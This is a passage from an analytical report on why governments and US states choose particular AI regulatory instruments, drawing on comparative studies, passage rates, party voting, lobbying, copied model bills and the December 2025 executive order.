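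Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is milder still. It tells companies to cooperate with government policy but sets no penalties. Officials can investigate harmful uses of AI and give advice. The government justified the bill on the grounds that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that many Japanese people were uneasy about the technology. Public unease was part of the case for a law that mostly promotes AI, since the government hoped that guidance would build enough trust for people to use it more.

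### What the comparative studies found

In 2018, Corinne Cath and colleagues compared early AI reports from the White House, the European Parliament and the British House of Commons. All three discussed ethical, social and economic problems, but none offered an overall political vision. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach later compared the national strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, but they imagined different futures for it. So even before most AI laws existed, governments described AI in similar terms but had no common plan for it.

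Mark and Morison (2025) argue in *Governing AI Decision‐Making*, published in *Politics and Governance*, that the way governments described the problem shaped their rules for algorithmic decisions. From a selection of prominent policy documents dated 2020 to early 2025, they identify the problem each government thought it was solving: an "innovation gap" in the United States, a "trust deficit" in the EU and a "stability risk" in China. For example, a government concerned that people don't trust AI may see regulation as a way to increase its use, while one concerned about slow innovation may see the same regulation as an obstacle.

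This fits the laws well, but it does not show that the descriptions came first. Mark and Morison often take the problem and the solution from the same document, and a government that has already chosen light regulation has good reason to describe heavy regulation as the problem. They also find that all three governments began to favour looser rules after 2024, even though they still described the problem differently. The descriptions therefore can't explain that change.

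Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured the language of official documents from 2023 to 2025. They divided the text into overlapping passages of 15 words and checked which terms appeared together more often than chance would produce. Their score for two terms, x and y, is

ln[p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −ln p(x,y)

where p(x) is the share of passages that contain x, and p(x,y) is the share that contain both. A score of 0 means that the terms appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that neither appears without the other. Suppose that "safety" appears in 100 of 1,000 passages and "health" in 50. Chance would put them together in five. If they appear together in 40, the score is about 0.65.

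| Documents | Term closest to "safety" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Health | 0.52 |
| United States | Robustness | 0.38 |
| China | Stability | 0.24 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU, the United States and China mean different things by "AI". The EU sees it as a product that needs certification, the United States as a system that should perform reliably, and China as part of the infrastructure of a stable society. If they are right, governments that all say they fear "unsafe AI" may fear different things.

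The American result is weak because it probably rests on a single mention of "robustness". The passages overlap, so one mention of a word normally appears in 15 of them, and the published counts show "robustness" in just 15 American passages. "Stability" appears in 135 Chinese passages, or roughly nine mentions. The European result has far more data behind it, but "health and safety" is a standard phrase in European product law, so the result is good evidence that the drafters used familiar legal language and weaker evidence about what they feared.

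A similar study, *Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility* (Nizza, 2025), compares the AI Act with President Trump's executive orders on AI. Terms such as "compliance" and "provider" are common in the Act, while words such as "promote" and "leadership" are common in the orders. However, a statute sets duties for companies and an executive order gives instructions to government agencies, so their wording would differ even if the same fears lay behind both. Comparing the Act with California's or Colorado's statutes would be fairer.

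Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026), in *A question of style?*, do take American states into account. They find that the EU tries to anticipate risks with one comprehensive set of rules, while American legislators act on specific risks once they are clearly present. They consider the American approach more stringent in practice because it is easier to enforce. The postponement of the EU's high-risk rules supports this view, but the American advantage in enforcement is easy to overstate. Colorado's first AI Act never took effect, New York City barely enforced its hiring law, and the EU's bans have applied since 2025.

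### Legal tradition, trust, industry and regime type

Legal tradition explains the form of many rules. The EU added AI to its product certification system, China built on decades of supervising internet content, and American legislators could leave more to existing discrimination law and the courts. But tradition explains less about whether a government acts at all. In Britain and Ireland, which legislature makes the rules seems to matter more. Britain followed the same European product rules as Germany until the end of 2020, yet it has not copied the AI Act. Ireland shares much of Britain's common-law tradition but has to apply the Act because it belongs to the EU.

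Differences in trust in government do little to explain these choices, because the American and seven-country surveys give conflicting results on whether people who trust their government are more likely to support regulation. In China, people may also hesitate to tell a pollster that they distrust the government.

A country's position in the AI industry can make its legislators more or less willing to regulate. Most of the companies that build the largest models are American or Chinese, so European legislators can impose duties on them at less cost to local firms. European governments became more cautious when local firms stood to lose from the rules. In late 2023, as the French company Mistral was becoming a serious developer, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the models behind chatbots. The final AI Act kept binding duties but reserved the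 strictest for the largest models.

Japan also lags behind the United States in AI, but it responded by promoting the technology. One difference is that foreign companies will accept many rules to keep selling to the EU's roughly 450 million people, while a smaller market like Japan's has less power over them. The strength of the local industry alone doesn't explain California's choices either. The state is home to most of the leading American developers, yet it has regulated them more than most states have.

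Competition explains the timing of the recent shift towards looser rules better than the other causes do. Legal traditions and regime types did not change around 2024, but governments became more worried about falling behind. Even so, the EU has since banned nudifying tools, China has introduced labels, and several American states have regulated frontier developers. Governments have mostly loosened or delayed rules that could slow their own industries, while still acting on narrower harms.

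Regime type best explains China's choice of instruments. Chinese participants in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment showed no statistically significant preference for safety over innovation, yet their government imposes the strictest checks before release. If fear shaped those checks, it was mainly officials' fear, and those officials do not have to win competitive elections. But regime type cannot explain why AI laws in democracies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Germany range from almost nothing to a long list of bans and duties.

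Despite these differences, several governments have responded to the fear of losing control of AI in much the same way. The EU, South Korea, California and New York all use a size threshold to identify the largest models, and require their developers to assess serious risks and tell the authorities or the public something about them. None of the four requires a licence. Their rules on bias differ far more. Fear of losing control may lead governments to similar instruments whatever their traditions. They may also have listened to the same small group of experts and companies, since few people know how to test such models.

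### How Europe and America changed places

The longer history of regulation suggests that Europe is not cautious by nature. The political scientist David Vogel compared five decades of American and European rules on health, safety and the environment in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012). From about 1960 to 1990, the United States was usually stricter. In 1978, for example, it banned most aerosol sprays that damage the ozone layer, years before most of Europe acted. After about 1990, the EU became stricter on many new risks, including genetically modified food and toxic chemicals, while American federal rules changed much less.

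Vogel gives three main reasons for the reversal. First, scandals such as mad cow disease made Europeans demand more protection, while public pressure for new rules weakened in the United States. Second, American conservatives became more hostile to regulation, but European governments of both left and right grew more willing to support it. Third, the EU adopted the precautionary principle, which allows officials to act before the scientific evidence is certain, whereas American officials increasingly wanted proof that a rule's benefits would justify its costs.

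Only the first of these reasons is about public fear, and it fits AI poorly, because Americans and Germans now want safety about equally. The other two fit better, since congressional leaders and the president have resisted new rules, and the AI Act regulates some harms before they are common. Vogel's history also weakens the argument that legal tradition explains the difference. American law had much the same foundations in 1975 as in 2005, but in the earlier period the United States adopted some of the world's strictest rules.

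Other researchers doubt that the two sides changed places. In *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), Jonathan Wiener and colleagues drew a sample of 100 risks from a list of nearly 3,000, partly to avoid relying on famous cases. They found only a slight overall shift towards greater European precaution, with large differences between risks.

AI law looks more like the pattern that Wiener and colleagues found, with neither side of the Atlantic consistently more cautious. San Francisco stopped its police from using face recognition five years before the EU adopted narrower limits. The EU still plans to require checks for bias in hiring software, while Colorado has repealed its own requirement. European and Californian rules for the largest models have much in common, though the European fines are far higher. A comparison based on one fear can therefore easily give the wrong impression of the others.

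## Do party, lobbying and copied bills explain the instrument better than fear?

American states share a constitution and most of a legal tradition, so comparing them avoids some of the differences that complicate comparisons between countries. Studies of their AI bills suggest that fear influences which subjects legislators take up, but that party, industry pressure and copied text influence the choice of instrument more than fear does. The evidence is limited because hardly any studies record both the fear behind a bill and the instrument it uses.

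### Few bills become law

State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144 of them, or 12%, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Counting only the enacted laws can mislead. Suppose sponsors who fear bias introduce 50 bills requiring audits and 50 requiring notices, and two audit bills and ten notice bills pass. Notices would make up 83% of the laws, so someone who saw only the laws could easily conclude that fear of bias leads to disclosure, even though half the bills required audits.

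Some studies look only at laws. For example, the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026) analyses 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025. Studying laws is a sensible way to find out what the rules are, but it shows little about what else legislators considered.

Narrower counts give similar passage rates. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) used a list of 181 state bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which (15%) passed. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* covers 210 bills from 2025 that could affect private companies, about 9% of which passed their legislatures.

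The laws that pass are also unusual in content. MultiState sorts the 144 from 2025 as follows.

| What the law does | Number of laws |
|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes or other specific misuses of AI, mostly deepfakes | 67 |
| Puts requirements on private companies that develop or use AI | 28 |
| Creates no requirements, for instance by setting up a study group | 27 |
| Puts requirements only on government | 22 |

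Only about one in 43 bills introduced that year became a law with requirements for private developers or users of AI. These few laws contain most of the state audits, notices and reporting duties that people argue about.

Passage rates by subject would show which fears most often lead to laws, but the available figures are poor. *How different states are approaching AI*, a Brookings study (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025), counted 260 bills up to late June 2025. Governors had signed six of the 13 bills on employment and two of the 29 on automated decisions, but none of the 53 on intimate images and child abuse material. That last figure is hard to reconcile with the deepfake laws MultiState lists. The study also found only 22 new laws on any AI subject, whereas *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 121 by almost the same date. With so many laws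 missing, the study's ranking of subjects is unreliable.

In a later count from the same Brookings project, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) sorted 386 bills into three themes. By October 2025, 38.6% of the bills on responsible governance had passed, compared with 15.5% of those on transparency and an even smaller share of those protecting individuals. About 80% of the transparency bills were still pending, so their pass rate could rise. Denford and colleagues suspect that the governance bills passed easily because they mostly built institutions, which few people oppose.

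MultiState's figures fit the same explanation, though its count is probably incomplete too. About a third of the 2025 laws either required nothing or applied only to government. Bills that require little of private companies seem to pass most easily, whatever fear prompted them.

### Party

Parinandi and colleagues tracked states year by year to see what made them more likely to adopt an AI law. States were less likely to adopt one when unemployment was higher. If unemployment makes people more afraid for their jobs, this is the opposite of what we would expect if fear simply led to laws. The researchers suggest that legislators didn't want to seem to be promoting a technology that destroys jobs.

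The pandemic could instead explain why adoption was less likely when unemployment was higher. Unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic cut many legislative sessions short, and the statistical model allows for a steady trend over time but not for one exceptional year. Adoption was also less likely when inflation was higher, but the study used the national inflation rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so it cannot separate inflation from anything else that changed across the country that year.

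Party had a clearer effect on how individual legislators voted. Parinandi and colleagues collected more than 1,700 votes from 32 roll calls, mostly on final passage. Two coders read each bill and classed it as consumer protection if it protected the public from discrimination or the misuse of AI, or promoted equal opportunity. In the study's model, the estimated chance of a yes vote on these bills was 99.8% for Democrats and 84% for Republicans. There was no clear difference between the parties on the other bills, many of which promoted economic development.

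Even 84% is high, partly because leaders rarely hold a final vote on a bill they expect to lose. By the final vote, sponsors have often removed the clauses the other party disliked most, so the 16-point gap probably understates how much party affects a bill's contents.

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, provides better evidence about instruments, from a survey of 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. Similar shares of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, but the parties preferred different instruments. 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, and most Republicans wanted less formal oversight. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, and about 43 of them were Democrats, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

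The parties differed on some instruments but not others. Across the sample, 45% would have supported making companies assess the risks of certain AI products, with no significant difference between the parties. Republicans were much less willing to expand the government's capacity and expertise in AI.

Party can also affect the fear. 51% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits. When party shapes fear in this way, comparing people with the same fear would hide part of party's influence.

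Illinois shows how a stronger instrument can divide legislators who had agreed on a weaker one. In 2019 both parties supported a law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required employers that relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report applicants' race and ethnicity. A small group of Republicans voted against it, although a Republican supporter described it as "dipping our toe in the water". The comparison is imperfect because the subject had also changed, from privacy and openness to racial bias.

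*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, another Brookings study (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), looked for combinations of conditions that go with many or few AI bills. It found the most activity in younger states that lean Democratic and in rich states with Democratic governors. Republican-leaning states and older, poorer ones introduced fewer bills. But the study did not compare states by size, and the leaders include New York, California and Illinois, which have large populations and busy legislatures. The study also dates its 385 bills to January 2023 through October 2025 in one place and to the 2025 session in another.

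By mid-2026 the parties differed little in whether they legislated on AI. In states where one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers, 61% of Republican states and 69% of Democratic ones had enacted an AI law that year, according to Brennen. Eight Republican states and six Democratic ones had passed laws on companion chatbots or something similar. The Republican bills were more likely to require strong age checks and parental oversight. So party affects which instruments legislators prefer as well as how much regulation they want.

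Party also determines whether fears about frontier models become law. Members of both parties have sponsored federal bills about losing control of AI, but only Democratic states regulate frontier developers. Fear is still the reason to act, but party often determines whether a state regulates and which instrument it chooses.

### Lobbying

In the clearest case of an industry supplying the motive for a law, Idaho opened pretrial risk scores to public inspection in 2019. Such scores threaten companies that sell bail bonds, because judges may use them to release defendants without bail. According to Jacobson and colleagues, Jeff Clayton, who ran a trade group for those companies called the American Bail Coalition, was central to drafting and amending the bill.

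The bill's supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. A representative of Idaho's criminal defence lawyers replied that bias in the software was "theoretical", while the existing bail system was already unfair to poor defendants. The bill's Republican sponsor then emphasised openness, and legislators dropped the requirement to show that the tools were free of bias. Clayton had told legislators that transparency mattered most, whether or not anyone could solve racial bias.

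Commercial interest explains much of why this bill existed, but less of why it passed unanimously. Some legislators became interested after the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Legislators already had some reason to fear opaque government software, and the bail industry could use that fear.

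More often, companies try to weaken or stop a bill. In 2021, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed or sought large changes to a Colorado bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and it passed on a party-line vote. A year later, only two witnesses opposed another Colorado bill, which restricted face recognition. One was from a security trade association and the other from the face recognition company Clearview AI. Six academics supported the bill, and it won more Republican votes than the insurance bill.

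The contrast suggests that Republicans resist regulation more when established businesses organise against it. This fits the survey, in which Republican legislators gave private companies' views much more weight than Democrats did. But the face recognition bill mainly restricted public bodies, which could also explain its wider support. Jacobson and colleagues add that AI developers were poorly organised in these years and have since become better at lobbying.

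Amendments show what legislators cut from a bill more clearly than why they cut it. MultiState reports that Texas legislators removed many private-sector requirements from a broad AI bill in 2025 and applied them only to government, but it does not say who asked for the change. Colorado's first AI Act and the frontier bills in California and New York are more informative, because companies had publicly objected to clauses that legislators later cut.

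Companies also change their positions. OpenAI endorsed Illinois's frontier bill, which requires yearly outside audits, after opposing similar efforts elsewhere, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). OpenAI saw the bill as a way for a few large states to set a standard that the rest of the market follows. A company that already has to comply with California's and New York's laws has less to lose from a similar third law.

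AI companies and investors have also begun to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants one national AI policy instead of different state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours stronger AI safeguards.

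The committee appeared two months after New York's legislature passed the strict version of the RAISE Act, so it cannot explain the original bill. It could have made politicians more cautious during the negotiations that weakened the bill later that year, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did. The effect of election spending on a particular clause is especially hard to trace, because a legislator who drops a clause to avoid an expensive campaign has no reason to say so.

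Lobbying therefore mostly determines how much of an instrument stays in a bill after fear has led legislators to include it. But in Idaho, an industry that wanted a law for its own reasons helped write one.

### Copying

Legislators often borrow text, which can give a state an instrument that nobody there designed. The ACLU and Brown University searched for borrowed text in 1,804 state and federal bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025. Their paper, *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), compares the bills with three "model bills", one each from Workday, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group that writes model laws for mostly conservative legislators.

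The researchers used software to split each bill and template into sentences and score how closely the sentences matched, based on how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other. They called a bill highly similar to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences, each ten words or longer, scored 80% or more.

| Template | Similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
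| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 |

These 25 matches amount to at most 1.4% of the bills. But the method misses reworded text, and the search did not cover borrowing from other states' bills. None of the matches is from Colorado, even though a critic traced the state's 2024 AI Act to a template from a human resources technology company. The search also did not pick up a Connecticut bill that journalists had linked to Workday's template. The true extent of copying must be larger, by an unknown amount.

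Workday and the Lawyers' Committee both offered text on discrimination by automated systems. A legislator worried about bias could start from the company's draft or the civil rights group's, so the same fear could produce different rules. After 2024, when journalists and campaigners drew attention to Workday's template, matches with it fell. Pham and colleagues think the publicity may have contributed, although their figures for 2025 cover less than four months.

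Colorado's Act in turn became a template. Dawson and colleagues found that bills in Georgia, Illinois, Iowa and Maryland followed it closely. By August 2025, the Illinois bill was still in committee and the other three had died there. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill with fewer requirements, but the governor vetoed it, according to IAPP's *US state AI legislation*. Copying brought Colorado's impact assessments to other legislatures, but none of these bills had become law.

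States can adopt some parts of another state's law without the others. New York adopted much of California's SB 53 but not its whistleblower protection. In 2026 Connecticut did the reverse, enacting whistleblower protection without requiring frontier developers to assess risks, report incidents or hire auditors, according to Brennen.

Fear of losing control may explain why all three states looked at frontier developers, but it cannot explain why Connecticut adopted the clause that New York left out. Both states could draw on existing text, and local bargaining decided which parts they used. Copying therefore explains the form of some laws better than fear does, but a legislature still needs a reason to consider a bill on that subject.

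### The December 2025 order

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and told the Commerce Department to consider withholding federal broadband money from states whose AI laws it found "onerous". The order also called for a proposed federal law that would preempt, or override, many state AI rules, because a president cannot cancel a state law by order. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

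The order exempted some subjects from the proposed preemption, including child safety, data-centre infrastructure and state governments' own purchases and use of AI. The exemptions depend on a law's subject, regardless of how strict it is. A state could ban a chatbot to protect children, while a much milder requirement to give notice about hiring software might be preempted. This gave legislators a reason to act on some fears and leave others alone.

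The states' next moves partly fit this. California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, and 14 states had followed with similar laws by July 1, 2026. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad rules against algorithmic discrimination over the same months. But he thinks that child safety and data centres would have attracted attention anyway, and Colorado had postponed its law on bias before the order.

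The number of data-centre laws hardly changed, from 27 by July 1, 2025 to 28 by the same date in 2026, but their content did. For 15 years, state laws on data centres had mostly offered tax breaks. Many of the new ones gave states more control over how data centres are built and run, or protected residents from higher electricity bills. If the order affected these laws, it did so by leaving states free to respond to a local fear.

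The order may also have discouraged some states from passing any AI laws. By July 1, 29 states had enacted AI laws in 2026, ten fewer than a year before. But Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, which could account for up to four of the ten, and other legislatures were still meeting.

The threat to broadband money doesn't clearly explain which states passed AI laws. At that point, states with new AI laws had an average of $742 million in broadband funding, and those without had $921 million. The gap could suggest that states with more to lose were more cautious, but it depends on California. Brennen calculated that a law there would reverse it, to $874 million for states with new laws and $780 million for those without, and California has since passed several.

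So far, federal pressure seems at most to have made some fears safer for states to legislate on than others. It did not create the fear of harmful chatbots or determine the remedies for it. A preemption law would do far more, because it could remove rules that states had already adopted.

### What the data cannot show

The obvious way to test fear against rival explanations is to list each bill's stated fear, its instruments, its sponsors' party and its fate. Most studies use categories that make this impossible. The ACLU and Brown study mixes responses (task forces), sectors (health) and technologies (synthetic content). A bill requiring hospitals to disclose their use of AI would probably count under health, which wouldn't show whether its sponsor feared bias or medical errors. Parinandi and colleagues group several fears and instruments under consumer protection.

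The AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA) comes closer, because it codes each document separately for risks, harms and governance strategies, such as evaluation or disclosure. In *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, Arnold, Schiff and colleagues leave for future research the question of how far policy problems are paired with relevant solutions. When they published the archive in 2024, the codes applied to whole documents. A law coded for bias, job loss, audits and training might use audits against bias and training against job loss, but the codes alone would not show this.

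Researchers have used the archive mostly to map risks. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 proposed and enacted federal documents that were last active between January 2020 and January 2026. The researchers scored each document from 1 to 3 on each of 24 risks, where 1 meant no mention, 2 a brief mention and 3 a detailed account of measures against the risk. The documents covered security, robustness and governance failures much more than most social and economic risks, such as the devaluation of human effort. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it described measures against it in detail.

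If federal documents followed public worry, we would expect economic risks to rank higher, since job loss is among the worries people mention most. But AGORA generally leaves out laws that are not specifically about AI. It therefore omits unemployment insurance, the main federal protection for people who lose their jobs to software.

A language model assigned the scores, after a trial on six documents that human reviewers had also scored. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which ran the project, warns that the model tends to score documents as covering a risk when they only use the language of governance. The broad pattern is probably right, but small differences between risks may not be real.

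Enacted laws alone would provide too few cases, even with perfect coding. Four fears and six instruments make 24 combinations, so the 28 state laws from 2025 with requirements for private developers or users would average about one per combination, even before researchers separated them by party or checked for copied text. There are enough bills for a proper comparison, but researchers would have to code them clause by clause and follow each clause through its amendments. That would show, for example, whether Republican and Democratic sponsors who name the same harm start with different instruments, or start with the same one and lose different parts of it through amendment.
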